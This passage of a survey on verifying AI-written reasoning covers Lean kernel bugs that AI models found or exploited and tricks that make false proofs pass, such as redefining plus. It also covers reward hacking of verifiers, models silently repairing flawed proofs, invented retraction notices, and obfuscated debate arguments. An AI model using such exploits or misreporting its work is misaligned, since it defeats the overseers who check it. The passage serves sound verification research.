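| Question set | Traces that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (invented facts and rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
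| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

A pass is good evidence that the answer is right on ProofWriter, but it hardly changes the odds on the biomedical questions, where three quarters of the traces failed. Many of those failures probably came from translation errors or missing premises, because 75% of the traces are unlikely to have contained bad logic when 81% of the answers were correct, although the earlier audits show that this is possible. These figures measure whether answers were correct, so they don't give the share of unsound traces that passed.

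Lean can also check individual steps. A Lean proof is usually a series of *tactics*, commands that each simplify what remains to be proved. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) points out that a tactic without an error is locally sound even if a later one fails, so Lean's error log already marks the faulty steps. This works well when the model reasons in Lean from the start.

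A proof assistant works less well as a check on prose. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) had a model write a trace for a logic problem and then a complete Lean proof of it. Only 13.8% of attempts passed on one set of problems and 4.4% on a harder set. The proofs that passed were typically a single automated command, which showed that the conclusion followed but bore little relation to the reasoning in the trace. Attempt 3 had the same problem, with built-in arithmetic in place of Lean's automation.

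A mismatch between logical conventions can also look like bad reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) reports a test of Lean on 187 questions from a logic benchmark. Lean's results matched 99.0% of the answers marked "true" but only 36.6% of those marked "false". The benchmark treats a statement as false if nothing in the given facts supports it, whereas in Lean's logic, failing to prove a statement doesn't prove it false. The low figure therefore doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, and a user who took it at face value would reject many answers that are correct under the benchmark's rules.

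### What a proof assistant's verdict rests on

Lean's tactics can be long and complicated programs, but nobody has to trust them, because each tactic must produce a complete proof in a basic logical language, and a much smaller program called the *kernel* checks that proof. For example, a number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so Lean rejects a proof that 3 is odd if it uses k = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

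A user still has to trust the proof assistant's kernel, the logic it implements, any compiled code the proof relies on, and the definitions in the theorem statement.

The logic is the least worrying of these. Lean normally uses three standard axioms, and a command lists the axioms behind any theorem. Lean's logic was already known to be consistent exactly when ordinary set theory plus infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" (very large infinite sizes) is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that the two systems also have exactly the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, a language for statements about whole numbers and sets of them. Someone who accepts that version of set theory therefore has no extra reason to doubt Lean's logic on such statements.

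Lean can run a calculation as a fast compiled program and accept the result as an extra axiom, but this is riskier because it means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case where the compiled code and Lean's logical definition gave different results. For a request for one byte of text at an enormous position, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. Together, the two results imply that an empty string isn't empty, and any statement can be derived from that contradiction, including Fermat's last theorem. The kernel worked correctly, and the extra axiom appeared in the list of axioms, so a user who checked the list would have noticed it. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

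Definitions are the easiest thing to abuse in a proof assistant. The discussion *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows that one line of code can make the plus sign mean multiplication. Lean then accepts "1 + 0 = 0", and the proof passes the standard checks, because 1 × 0 is 0.

### Bugs in the kernel

Several kernel bugs were found in the summer of 2026. The best known allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which was produced with AI assistance, on July 25. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel skipped a check on part of some data type definitions, so a malformed expression there could make it accept a contradiction. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, also accepted the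 proof, but only in a week-old version with a different bug, which the proof also exploited. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a short version of the exploit.

Ordinary Lean code could not trigger this bug, because another part of Lean catches the malformed expression first. Triggering it took a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another bug, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, that required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. The release notes for *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) report more bugs that OpenAI's internal models found or exploited. Nanoda caught both exploits of one of these bugs but accepted a false proof based on another.

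The practical effect is therefore small for people who write honest proofs, but it may be larger for AI-written proofs. Training that rewards a model for proofs the kernel accepts also rewards it for exploiting a bug in the kernel. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones and recommends checking both with a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation and confirms that its statement and definitions exactly match those in the trusted file and that it uses only permitted axioms. It can also recheck the proof with several kernels.

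Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that extra kernels are worth the trouble and compares them to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first one. Writing about the Collatz episode, Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several in a postmortem. Nanoda had caught all the further bugs that an OpenAI researcher found with a specialized AI. These bugs came from deliberate testing, not from a false theorem that anyone believed, so Paulson's point partly stands. But someone checking proofs from a model that might exploit bugs faces the situation the tests imitated.

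The newest response is to prove that a kernel is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude models wrote a kernel called con-leche and, under close supervision, proved that it can't accept a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular, and a bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche go wrong. A second version, written in Rust, guards against that because the two compilers are unlikely to share the same bug. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura writes that the current approach to external checking doesn't scale to the largest new projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

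Solvers have bugs too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced overflow check in a widely used solver could have invalidated the verification of cryptographic programs.

### A correct proof of a different statement

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what the author meant. The two can differ even when the translation looks word for word, because Lean gives a value to some expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. For example, dividing by zero gives zero, and subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0.

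| Statement | Ordinary reading | Literal translation into Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Some real number *x* has 1/*x* = 0. | False | True, because *x* = 0 works |
| Some natural number *n* has *n* − 1 = *n*. | False | True, because *n* = 0 works |
| *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* for all natural numbers *a* and *b*. | True | False, because 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3 |

Lean would certify the claims in the first two rows, which most readers would call false, and reject the claim in the third, which they would call true. These conventions do less harm inside a proof than in a statement. For example, Lean's rule for cancelling a common factor *x* still requires a proof that *x* isn't zero, so it would stop a model that divided by *x* without ruling out that case.

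More advanced definitions can cause similar errors. One textbook statement in Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues' *Beyond Compilation* (2026) says that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The statement assumes that the matrices have inverses, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean translation but doesn't contain the identity, so the translation is false although the textbook statement is true. Two of the three human reviewers marked the translation down, and the third gave it 10 out of 10.

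### How often translations are wrong

*Beyond Compilation* measured how often Lean translations compile but misstate the source, using 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation *compiles* if Lean accepts it as well formed, which doesn't require a proof. The researchers counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models both gave it at least 9 out of 10. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could read Lean's error messages and try again, produced 198 translations that compiled, but only 131 counted as faithful. Three people then reviewed the other 67, and at least two of them found a real mismatch in 54. At least 27% of the translations that compiled therefore differed in meaning from the source.

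The error messages caused many of the unfaithful translations. A model that keeps editing a statement until Lean accepts it can change what the statement means. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them as unfaithful. With error messages, it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76. The feedback was still useful overall, because the number of faithful translations rose from 45 to 127.

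Newer models do much better. On a single try, 94% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's compiled, and GPT-5.2 as judge accepted 83% from each. Two models reviewed the 54 rejections, classed only 4 as translation errors, and attributed most of the others to mistakes by the judge. The true error rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, and both translating models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, mistranslation of textbook statements seems to have gone from common to rare within a few model generations. Assuming the same for research papers would be risky, because they often introduce their own definitions.

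The simplest way to detect a bad translation is to use other models as judges, as this study did. On a random sample of another system's output, the two-judge rule agreed with the human majority in 54 of 59 cases, and 44 of the 46 translations it accepted were faithful. Its rejections were less reliable, and rejections become even less reliable as translators improve. Suppose a judge misjudges 10% of good translations and 10% of bad ones. Then 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of translations are bad, but only 8% are correct when 1% of translations are bad.

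A stricter method has Lean prove that a new translation and a trusted one imply each other. Any two true theorems imply each other trivially, so the method also requires each proof to use the other statement. It certified 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations as equivalent and left the rest undecided. The certificates are dependable, but the method only works when a trusted translation is available.

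The third option is to show the user the machine's interpretation of the proof. *LeanSide*, a tool for students by Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), translates each step of a student's proof into Lean, then back into plain language shown next to the original. Students can check the interpretation without reading any Lean. The tool marks every assumption as fine, because students may assume what they like, and checks only the claims they draw from their assumptions. This approach relies on the student to notice a mismatch between the original and the translation, but the student may have misunderstood the step in the first place.

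### When the translation repairs the argument

A faithful theorem statement isn't enough to check someone's reasoning. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², then said that both factors are nonnegative, although x − 1 is negative at *x* = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. A user who took that as a check of the original argument would have missed both errors.

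Lean code that accompanies a paper may not verify every step as the paper states it. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its accompanying Lean code. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the code needs five and uses a somewhat different argument. The final theorem can still be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. But the code doesn't verify the paper's estimate as written, so a mistake in it could go undetected.

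They also argue that resolving ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This claim covers every possible text, so it rules out a perfect translator but gives no error rate for ordinary text. The repaired proof is the more practical worry. A model that is better at mathematics will find it easier to fix what it is supposed to translate, so a strong prover can be a poor detector of unsound reasoning.

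One remedy is to tie each sentence to its own line of formal code, as LeanPRM does, and to limit how much automation may fill in. However, this stricter translation rejects more sound steps because they leave out routine detail, which is probably why so many of the steps that LeanPRM labels as faulty look sound. A more lenient translation fills in that detail but also corrects errors it should have preserved.

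### What has no formal oracle

Z3 can confirm that Charlie qualifies if Charlie was born in 2005, but not that the birth year is right. If the record is wrong and the year was 2001, every step of the check still passes, and the conclusion may be false. The same holds for any empirical premise, such as a measurement, a quotation or the result of an experiment. A formal check does at least list the premises that someone needs to verify, which the prose may have left unstated.

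External oracles can't check modelling choices either. The formula for the benefit rule treats anyone who lives with a parent as a child living with "their parent". The solver can't determine whether the rule covers a foster child or a student who is away during term, because that is a question about the law and the solver works equally well with either answer. In physics, a proof assistant can check a calculation that ignores air resistance, but not whether ignoring it was reasonable.

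An oracle also cannot establish that a result is relevant. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, mathematician Alex Kontorovich gives the example that Lean will certify 17 + 18 = 35, which is correct but not interesting. A trace can fail in the same way by proving something easier than the question requires. Every step would pass, and someone would have to compare the last line with the question to notice the mismatch.

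## Adversarial readers that work the inference out again

Unlike a formal checker, a second reader can question a premise, a simplification or the relevance of a result, and doesn't need the argument translated into formal language. But good writing can mislead a reader, and how easily it does so depends on how they read.

### Judging, searching and rederiving

A reader who *judges* decides whether the text is right as written. A reader who *searches* suspects errors and tries to list them. A reader who *rederives* works a step out from its premises without seeing the author's version, then compares the two. For example, attempt 4 claims that 51 is 30 + 24. A judge reads the sum and accepts or rejects it. A searcher looks through the working for a sum that fails. A rederiver sees only the instruction to split 51 into 30 and another number, writes 21, then finds that the author wrote 24.

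Asking a model to look for errors helps it find them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two open models on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when asked to verify the content, which still left more than three quarters undetected.

Judges and searchers both work with the flawed argument in front of them. A model's output depends on all the text it has received, so reading a confident false step makes the model more likely to write the same step itself. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways in which models pass bad olympiad proofs. Sometimes the model repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it, and sometimes it fills a gap in the argument without reporting it, much as the Lean translator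 in the previous section repaired a bad factorization. A model that works the inference out again without seeing the original step can't copy it, and the author's assurances that the step is obvious can't influence it.

### Regenerate and compare

Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, turned rederivation into a procedure for language models. In their main example, a model has to find the area inside a curve, which consists of the complex numbers *z* for which the real part of 1/*z* is 1/6. Writing *z* as *x* + *yi*, the model correctly reaches 6*x* = *x*² + *y*² in step 4. In step 5 it completes the square and gets (*x* − 3/2)² + *y*² = 9/4. SelfCheck tests step 5 with four separate requests to a model:

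1. **Find the target.** The model reads the solution up to step 5 and describes in one sentence what that step does. Here, it rewrites the equation in the standard form of a circle by completing the square.
2. **Collect the premises.** The model says which earlier steps or facts step 5 uses, in this case only step 4.
3. **Regenerate.** The model receives the target and step 4, but not step 5, and does the work again. It gets (*x* − 3)² + *y*² = 9, a circle with a radius of 3.
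4. **Compare.** The model sees both versions and says whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it or isn't directly related to it. A radius of 3 contradicts a radius of 3/2.

The area is therefore 9π, and the original answer of 9π/4 is wrong. SelfCheck repeats this for every step and combines the results into a score for the solution:

score = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(c + 0.3u))

Here c is the number of contradictions and u is the number of unrelated results. A solution with neither scores 1. One contradiction lowers the score to 0.54, and one unrelated result lowers it to 0.85.

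The researchers compared this procedure with simpler ones on 100 mathematics questions, using GPT-3.5 throughout.

| What the model did | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judged the whole solution | 55.0% |
| Judged each step, given everything before it | 57.2% |
| Searched each step for errors, given only its premises | 63.1% |
| Rederived each step from its premises and compared | 66.7% |

Rederiving did best, but giving the model less to read accounted for more of the improvement. The last gain of 3.6 points could be chance, because there were so few questions. These figures are also of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 was a very poor judge. On one set of competition problems, it approved every solution, including the wrong ones.

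Hiding the author's version doesn't completely remove the text's influence. The model still reads the original when it extracts the target and when it compares the results, and a false premise from an earlier step is carried into the new derivation. As with solvers, the choice of premises matters. A model rederiving the last step of attempt 3 would pass it if given the original question, because it could divide and get 17.

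### Models that grade proofs

Developers train most current proof graders to judge a proof or search it for errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict the score an expert gave it. Experts gave 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to those with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to fatally flawed ones. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

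Under this reward, a verifier that predicts 0 for a proof that deserves 0 earns full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported problems are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. The meta-verifier produced these ratings, so they are weaker evidence than new expert ratings would be.

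On the hardest problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it ran out of attempts. Expert graders judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Repeated checking by a trained verifier can therefore select very good proofs, at least in competition mathematics.

General-purpose models vary widely in how strictly they grade. *AdvancedMathBench* includes 888 model-written proofs of university-level results, which experts read in full. The table gives each grader's *false acceptance rate*, which is the share of unsound proofs it passed, and the share of sound proofs it rejected.

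| Grader | False acceptance rate | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

If half the proofs were unsound, 39% of those that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted would be unsound, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5. Ordinary proofs would probably be easier to grade, because the benchmark consists mainly of proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed. Newer models have come out since these tests in mid-2026.

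The two strictest graders also reject sound proofs. The researchers examined 95 sound proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected, and in 94 of them it had treated something minor, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a real error. *K2-Horizon* describes the same confusion in research papers, where a serious error and a harmless typo may each involve only a couple of symbols.

A model's skill at writing proofs carries over only partly to grading them. On 31 problems that eleven models both solved and graded, better provers tended to reject more of the unsound proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but accept fewer of the sound ones (−0.49). GPT-5.5 rarely left gaps or made false inferences in its own proofs, yet these accounted for most of the errors it missed in other models' proofs, which suggests that avoiding an error and noticing it are different skills.

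The instructions given to the reader also make a large difference. Naik and colleagues had a coding agent search for prompts that would make the open model GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed olympiad proofs. The model caught 137 of the flawed proofs using twelve prompts together, and 108 using the strictest single prompt. One of the twelve uses the model's habit of repairing proofs by asking it to make the repair openly, then to reject the proof if the repair was more than trivial.

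The figure of 137 makes the prompts look better than they are, because the agent developed them on those same proofs and some of them rejected up to 37.3% of sound ones. A revised set, which accepts a proof if at least eight of twelve verdicts favour it, did better on proofs the agent hadn't used. On one collection, it raised a 35-billion-parameter model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found a similar trade-off between requiring every judge to accept, which makes acceptance more trustworthy, and taking a majority vote, which passes more of the sound proofs.

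### A model reading its own work

A model that checks its own proof is likely to misunderstand the same things it misunderstood while writing. Shao and colleagues found that when their proof generator wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines a measure of this bias:

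self-acceptance gap = false acceptance rate on the model's own proofs − false acceptance rate on others' proofs

A model that accepts 40% of its own unsound proofs and 25% of other models' has a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap doesn't show whether the model favours its own style or misses the same errors when reading a proof as when writing one.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models could correct a mistake once told where it was but could not find it themselves, which was then the main limit on self-correction. The addition experiments with a small model showed that even being told the location isn't always enough.

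Training can reduce this limit. Shao and colleagues later rewarded their generator for assessing itself accurately (weighted 0.24) as well as for writing good proofs (0.76). Afterwards, it usually identified the real problems in proofs it couldn't complete. Another option is to use a different model as the checker. In Miao and colleagues' tests, using GPT-3.5's checks to help choose among GPT-4's answers to grade-school problems gave 88.1% accuracy, against 86.9% with GPT-4's own checks. On competition problems, where the checker needed more ability, GPT-4's checks did better, at 51.3% against 48.9%.

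### Natural errors in published papers

A paper is harder to check than a proof, because it may run to dozens of pages and the reader doesn't know whether it contains an error. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of 91 mistakes that researchers really made in 83 papers. The researchers had acknowledged every mistake, and each was serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a listed error.

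The 6.1% measures agreement with SPOT's list of errors. SPOT counts any report that isn't on the list as a false alarm, even if the error is real, and *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, notes a documented case of a true error outside the list. Son and colleagues examined some of the models' reports with experts and thought such cases very unlikely, so most of the reports probably were wrong.

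Detection improved greatly within a year. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested detection on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them with a single request. Google's tool, built on the same model, found 26. It divides a paper into sections, uses more computation on the difficult ones, then merges the section reports and checks them against a web search.

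One of the papers, on spaces of functions, wrongly claimed that certain maps never increase size in a strong technical sense. The response to the single request treated the claim as correct, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. Constructing a counterexample is closer to working the inference out again than to judging the paper's argument, because it refutes the claim however persuasive the argument is.

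These results aren't directly comparable with o3's 21.1%. The errors they cover are easier for a model that is good at mathematics, and Jayaram and colleagues matched reports to errors more leniently. The papers date from 2024 or later, so the newer model may also have seen some of the retraction notices in training.

The test did not count false alarms, but a survey of authors who tried an earlier version on their own papers gives some indication of how common they are. Of 124 respondents from a theoretical computer science conference, only 55.8% said the tool's feedback was mostly or entirely factual, and 11.6% said it had found a significant gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. The tool was still useful to authors because they can usually dismiss a false alarm about their own proof quickly, but a referee who didn't write the proof would find that much harder.

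*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured false alarms directly. The researchers ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers and used a second GPT-5 request to remove reports that looked wrong. They then examined all 316 remaining reports on 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They judged 86 of the confirmed errors to be potentially substantive. The checker reported at least one error in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers, so a report alone is almost no evidence about whether a paper's conclusions hold.

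A false claim of error can also be as fluent as a flawed proof. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) records 55 cases, out of about 49,000, in which a model said a sound article had been retracted. Models often invented a detailed retraction notice, in one case describing a nonexistent overlap with earlier publications. The rate is tiny, but the example shows why someone has to check a refutation as carefully as the original argument.

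### Planted errors

Nobody knows how many natural errors a paper contains, so researchers also insert their own, called *planted errors*, and count how many of these a checker misses.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight fields, with errors that included circular arguments and missing cases in proofs. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers and also gave the checkers unaltered copies, to see what they would report without planted errors. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors to complement their study of natural ones.

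| Study | Papers | Found by best system | Found by all systems together | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | AI | 60.0% | Not tested | 16.8% of reports (on published papers) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | 71.6% | 83.3% (six models) | Not measured |
| Litvak | Psychology | 71% | 93% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 70.6% | Not given | Below 10% for most systems |
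| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 81.1% | Not given | Below 10% for most systems |

The best systems found most of the planted errors, but a user may have to read many comments to find them. Of the 512 comments GPT-5.5 made on Litvak's ten papers, 71 identified a planted error, and nobody checked whether the others were right. When Nguyen and colleagues put their system online, users voted for 407 of its comments and against 283. A model attributed 109 of the negative votes to false alarms.

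Zubeldia and colleagues' low false-alarm rates are encouraging, but in most cases other models decided whether a report was false. For mathematics, the adjudicator was part of the researchers' own reviewing system, one of the twelve systems under test.

In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading. With the same instructions and the ability to run code, it found 91.1%, because it wrote short programs to recalculate the numbers. The researchers' own system retrieved and read the cited papers, which helped it find 46.7% of the astrophysics papers' errors about what a cited paper had found. No other system found more than 26.7% of these errors.

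The share of planted errors that a checker finds depends on who planted them and how. The models found nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so he made the next ones harder. *FLAWS* (2025) used a model to filter out errors that other models were likely to find more than about 20% of the time. A score of 70% on one collection may therefore reflect less skill than 40% on another. Models also wrote many of the planted errors, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that these may be the kinds that models detect most easily.

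Planted errors are useful for comparing checkers and for finding kinds of error that every checker misses. They can't show how many errors remain in real papers, because an inserted mistake usually conflicts with the text around it, whereas an author who believes a false lemma builds the rest of the argument on it. Tests that use natural errors avoid this problem, but they can only include errors that someone has already found, so both kinds of test leave out the most deceptive errors.

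### Shared blind spots

Using several readers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose two readers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all errors, and r is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two readers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second reader then misses 60% of the errors the first missed, instead of 20%.

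Readers' misses can correlate even if the readers have nothing in common, because some errors are hard for any reader to catch. The misses correlate more if the readers also share training data or habits of thought.

Repeated checks by one model are far from independent. The developers of *AdvancedMathBench* trained a verifier that rejected 77.0% of unsound proofs in a single pass. When they accepted a proof only if eight passes all approved it, the figure rose to 85.0%. With independent passes, an unsound proof would have got through about eight times in a million, not 15% of the time. The correlation had a benefit too. Eight independent passes would have rejected about 81% of the sound proofs, but the real ones rejected only 20.6%. (The test used 94 proofs, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

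Different models are less alike, but they still share many blind spots. If the eleven systems that Litvak ranks missed errors independently, the probability that all of them would miss a given error would be about 0.00015, the product of their miss rates. All eleven missed seven of the 100 errors, when even one would have been surprising. The same calculation for Nguyen and colleagues' six models gives 0.7% of errors missed by all of them, but the actual figure was 16.7%. Some of those may not have been errors, because the researchers judged 7 of a sample of 40 planted errors to be invalid or ambiguous.

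All seven errors that Litvak's systems missed were omissions. In one paper, he had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Searching a text for mistakes is a poor way to find omissions. Rederiving the results might catch some of them, because a reader can't recalculate a result if the paper no longer explains how the authors computed it.

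*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. It finds that agreement is substantially higher between models that share a developer or basic architecture, and between more accurate models. If this continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a second model will be less likely to catch them.

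A judge passes a false step if it fails to notice the error, but a model that rederives the step normally passes it only after making the same mistake. It therefore matters how often the rederiver's wrong results match the author's. If the rederiver gets 20% of the false steps wrong, and half of its wrong results match the author's, it will pass 10% of the false steps. The matching share may be much higher if the same model wrote the original, since models repeat some errors almost every time.

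The most direct way to reduce the overlap between readers is to use models from different developers. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors, while combining the general-purpose models raised the number found from 71 to 91. Different instructions also help. Two of Naik and colleagues' prompts led the same model to opposite verdicts on 51% of the proofs. Giving one reader something the others lack, such as a program to run or the text of a cited paper, also reduces the overlap, because that reader no longer depends only on what it learned in training.

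### Debate, and flaws that neither side can find

Developers can also train the writer and the reader against each other. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes two such methods. In a *prover-verifier game*, one model learns to write solutions that convince a weaker model, which learns to tell good solutions from bad. Kirchner and colleagues reported in 2024 that this made the solutions easier for people to check. The verifier has to keep improving, because a prover rewarded for convincing a fixed verifier will also learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Shao and colleagues faced the same problem and retrained their verifier on new proofs that were difficult for it to check.

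In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue before a judge who couldn't check the whole argument alone. In the recursive form, debater A splits a claim into smaller claims, and debater B picks one to dispute. A then splits that one, and they continue until the judge can check the disputed claim. If A divides an argument of 1,000 steps into ten parts each time, the judge has to check only one step after three rounds. This works if B can tell which part is false.

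An *obfuscated argument* is one whose flaw neither debater can locate with a feasible amount of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers as an example. Suppose debater A claims that 8,051 is prime. Since a composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, A can split the claim into three parts, saying that there is no factor from 2 to 29, none from 30 to 59 and none from 60 to 89. The third part is false because 8,051 is 83 × 97, and debater B can easily discover this.

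B can quickly establish that a number with hundreds of digits is composite, because fast tests can show this without finding the factors. But finding the factors may be infeasible. B then knows that one of A's claims is false but not which one. If B has to pick one of a thousand ranges, it will almost certainly choose a true claim and lose. A doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, so it can win a dishonest debate without being more capable than B.

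In prover-estimator debate, B instead gives a probability for each part, and A chooses a part and argues that B's probability for it is too high or too low. With a thousand ranges, B can give each claim 99.9%, which implies that one of them is probably false without requiring B to locate the flaw. If A can't distinguish the false part from the others, it can't point to the estimate that is badly wrong. This idea is formalized as *computational indistinguishability*, which means that no feasible computation can tell two cases apart.

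The protocol comes with a proof that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent, but the proof relies on a *stability* assumption. B's probabilities may be slightly off, so an honest A needs an argument whose conclusion still holds when they change slightly. This seems hardest to achieve in a long argument where every step is essential. If B gave each of 1,000 such steps a probability of 99.9% and treated them as independent, it would give the whole argument a probability of only 37%, even if every step were valid. A would have to find an argument with fewer essential steps, or make each step so easy to check that B was almost certain of it.

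## How well people check fluent reasoning

People may judge debates, and they supplied many of the labels that researchers use to score probes and model graders. A model grader's false acceptance rate of 27% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a careful person would accept unsound arguments. The experiments below mostly used medical papers and moral judgements, so their figures apply only roughly to proofs and reasoning traces.

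### What a person does when checking

A person can check the argument "*x*² = 5*x*, so dividing both sides by *x* gives *x* = 5" in four ways, and most people mix them. *Following the steps* means checking whether each line follows from the lines before it. Dividing both sides of an equation by the same thing is usually allowed, so someone reading at normal speed may accept this step. *Testing an example* means trying a particular case, such as *x* = 0, which also solves the equation and shows that the conclusion is wrong. *Recognizing a pattern of error* means knowing from experience that such arguments go wrong when they divide by a variable. *Trusting the author* means accepting the step because whoever wrote it seems competent, or because the answer is the expected one.

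Testing an example, much like deriving the step again, gives evidence that doesn't depend on how well the argument reads. Following the steps depends more on the text, and trust depends almost entirely on the text or its author. Trust also saves the most work, because nobody rechecks every theorem that a proof cites. If Klowden and Tao are right that polish no longer indicates mathematical judgement, trust based on the writing is the first of these four methods to become unreliable with model output.

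Careful readers also disagree. The three people who reviewed the faulty Lean translation about sets of matrices didn't all mark it down. Some disagreements are about standards. Guo and colleagues, for example, were stricter than Yeadon and colleagues about whether a logical gap counts as an error. A comparison between people and machines therefore depends on who the people are and what they count as an error.

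### Errors planted in papers sent to referees

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent reports commented on two of the eight weaknesses on average.

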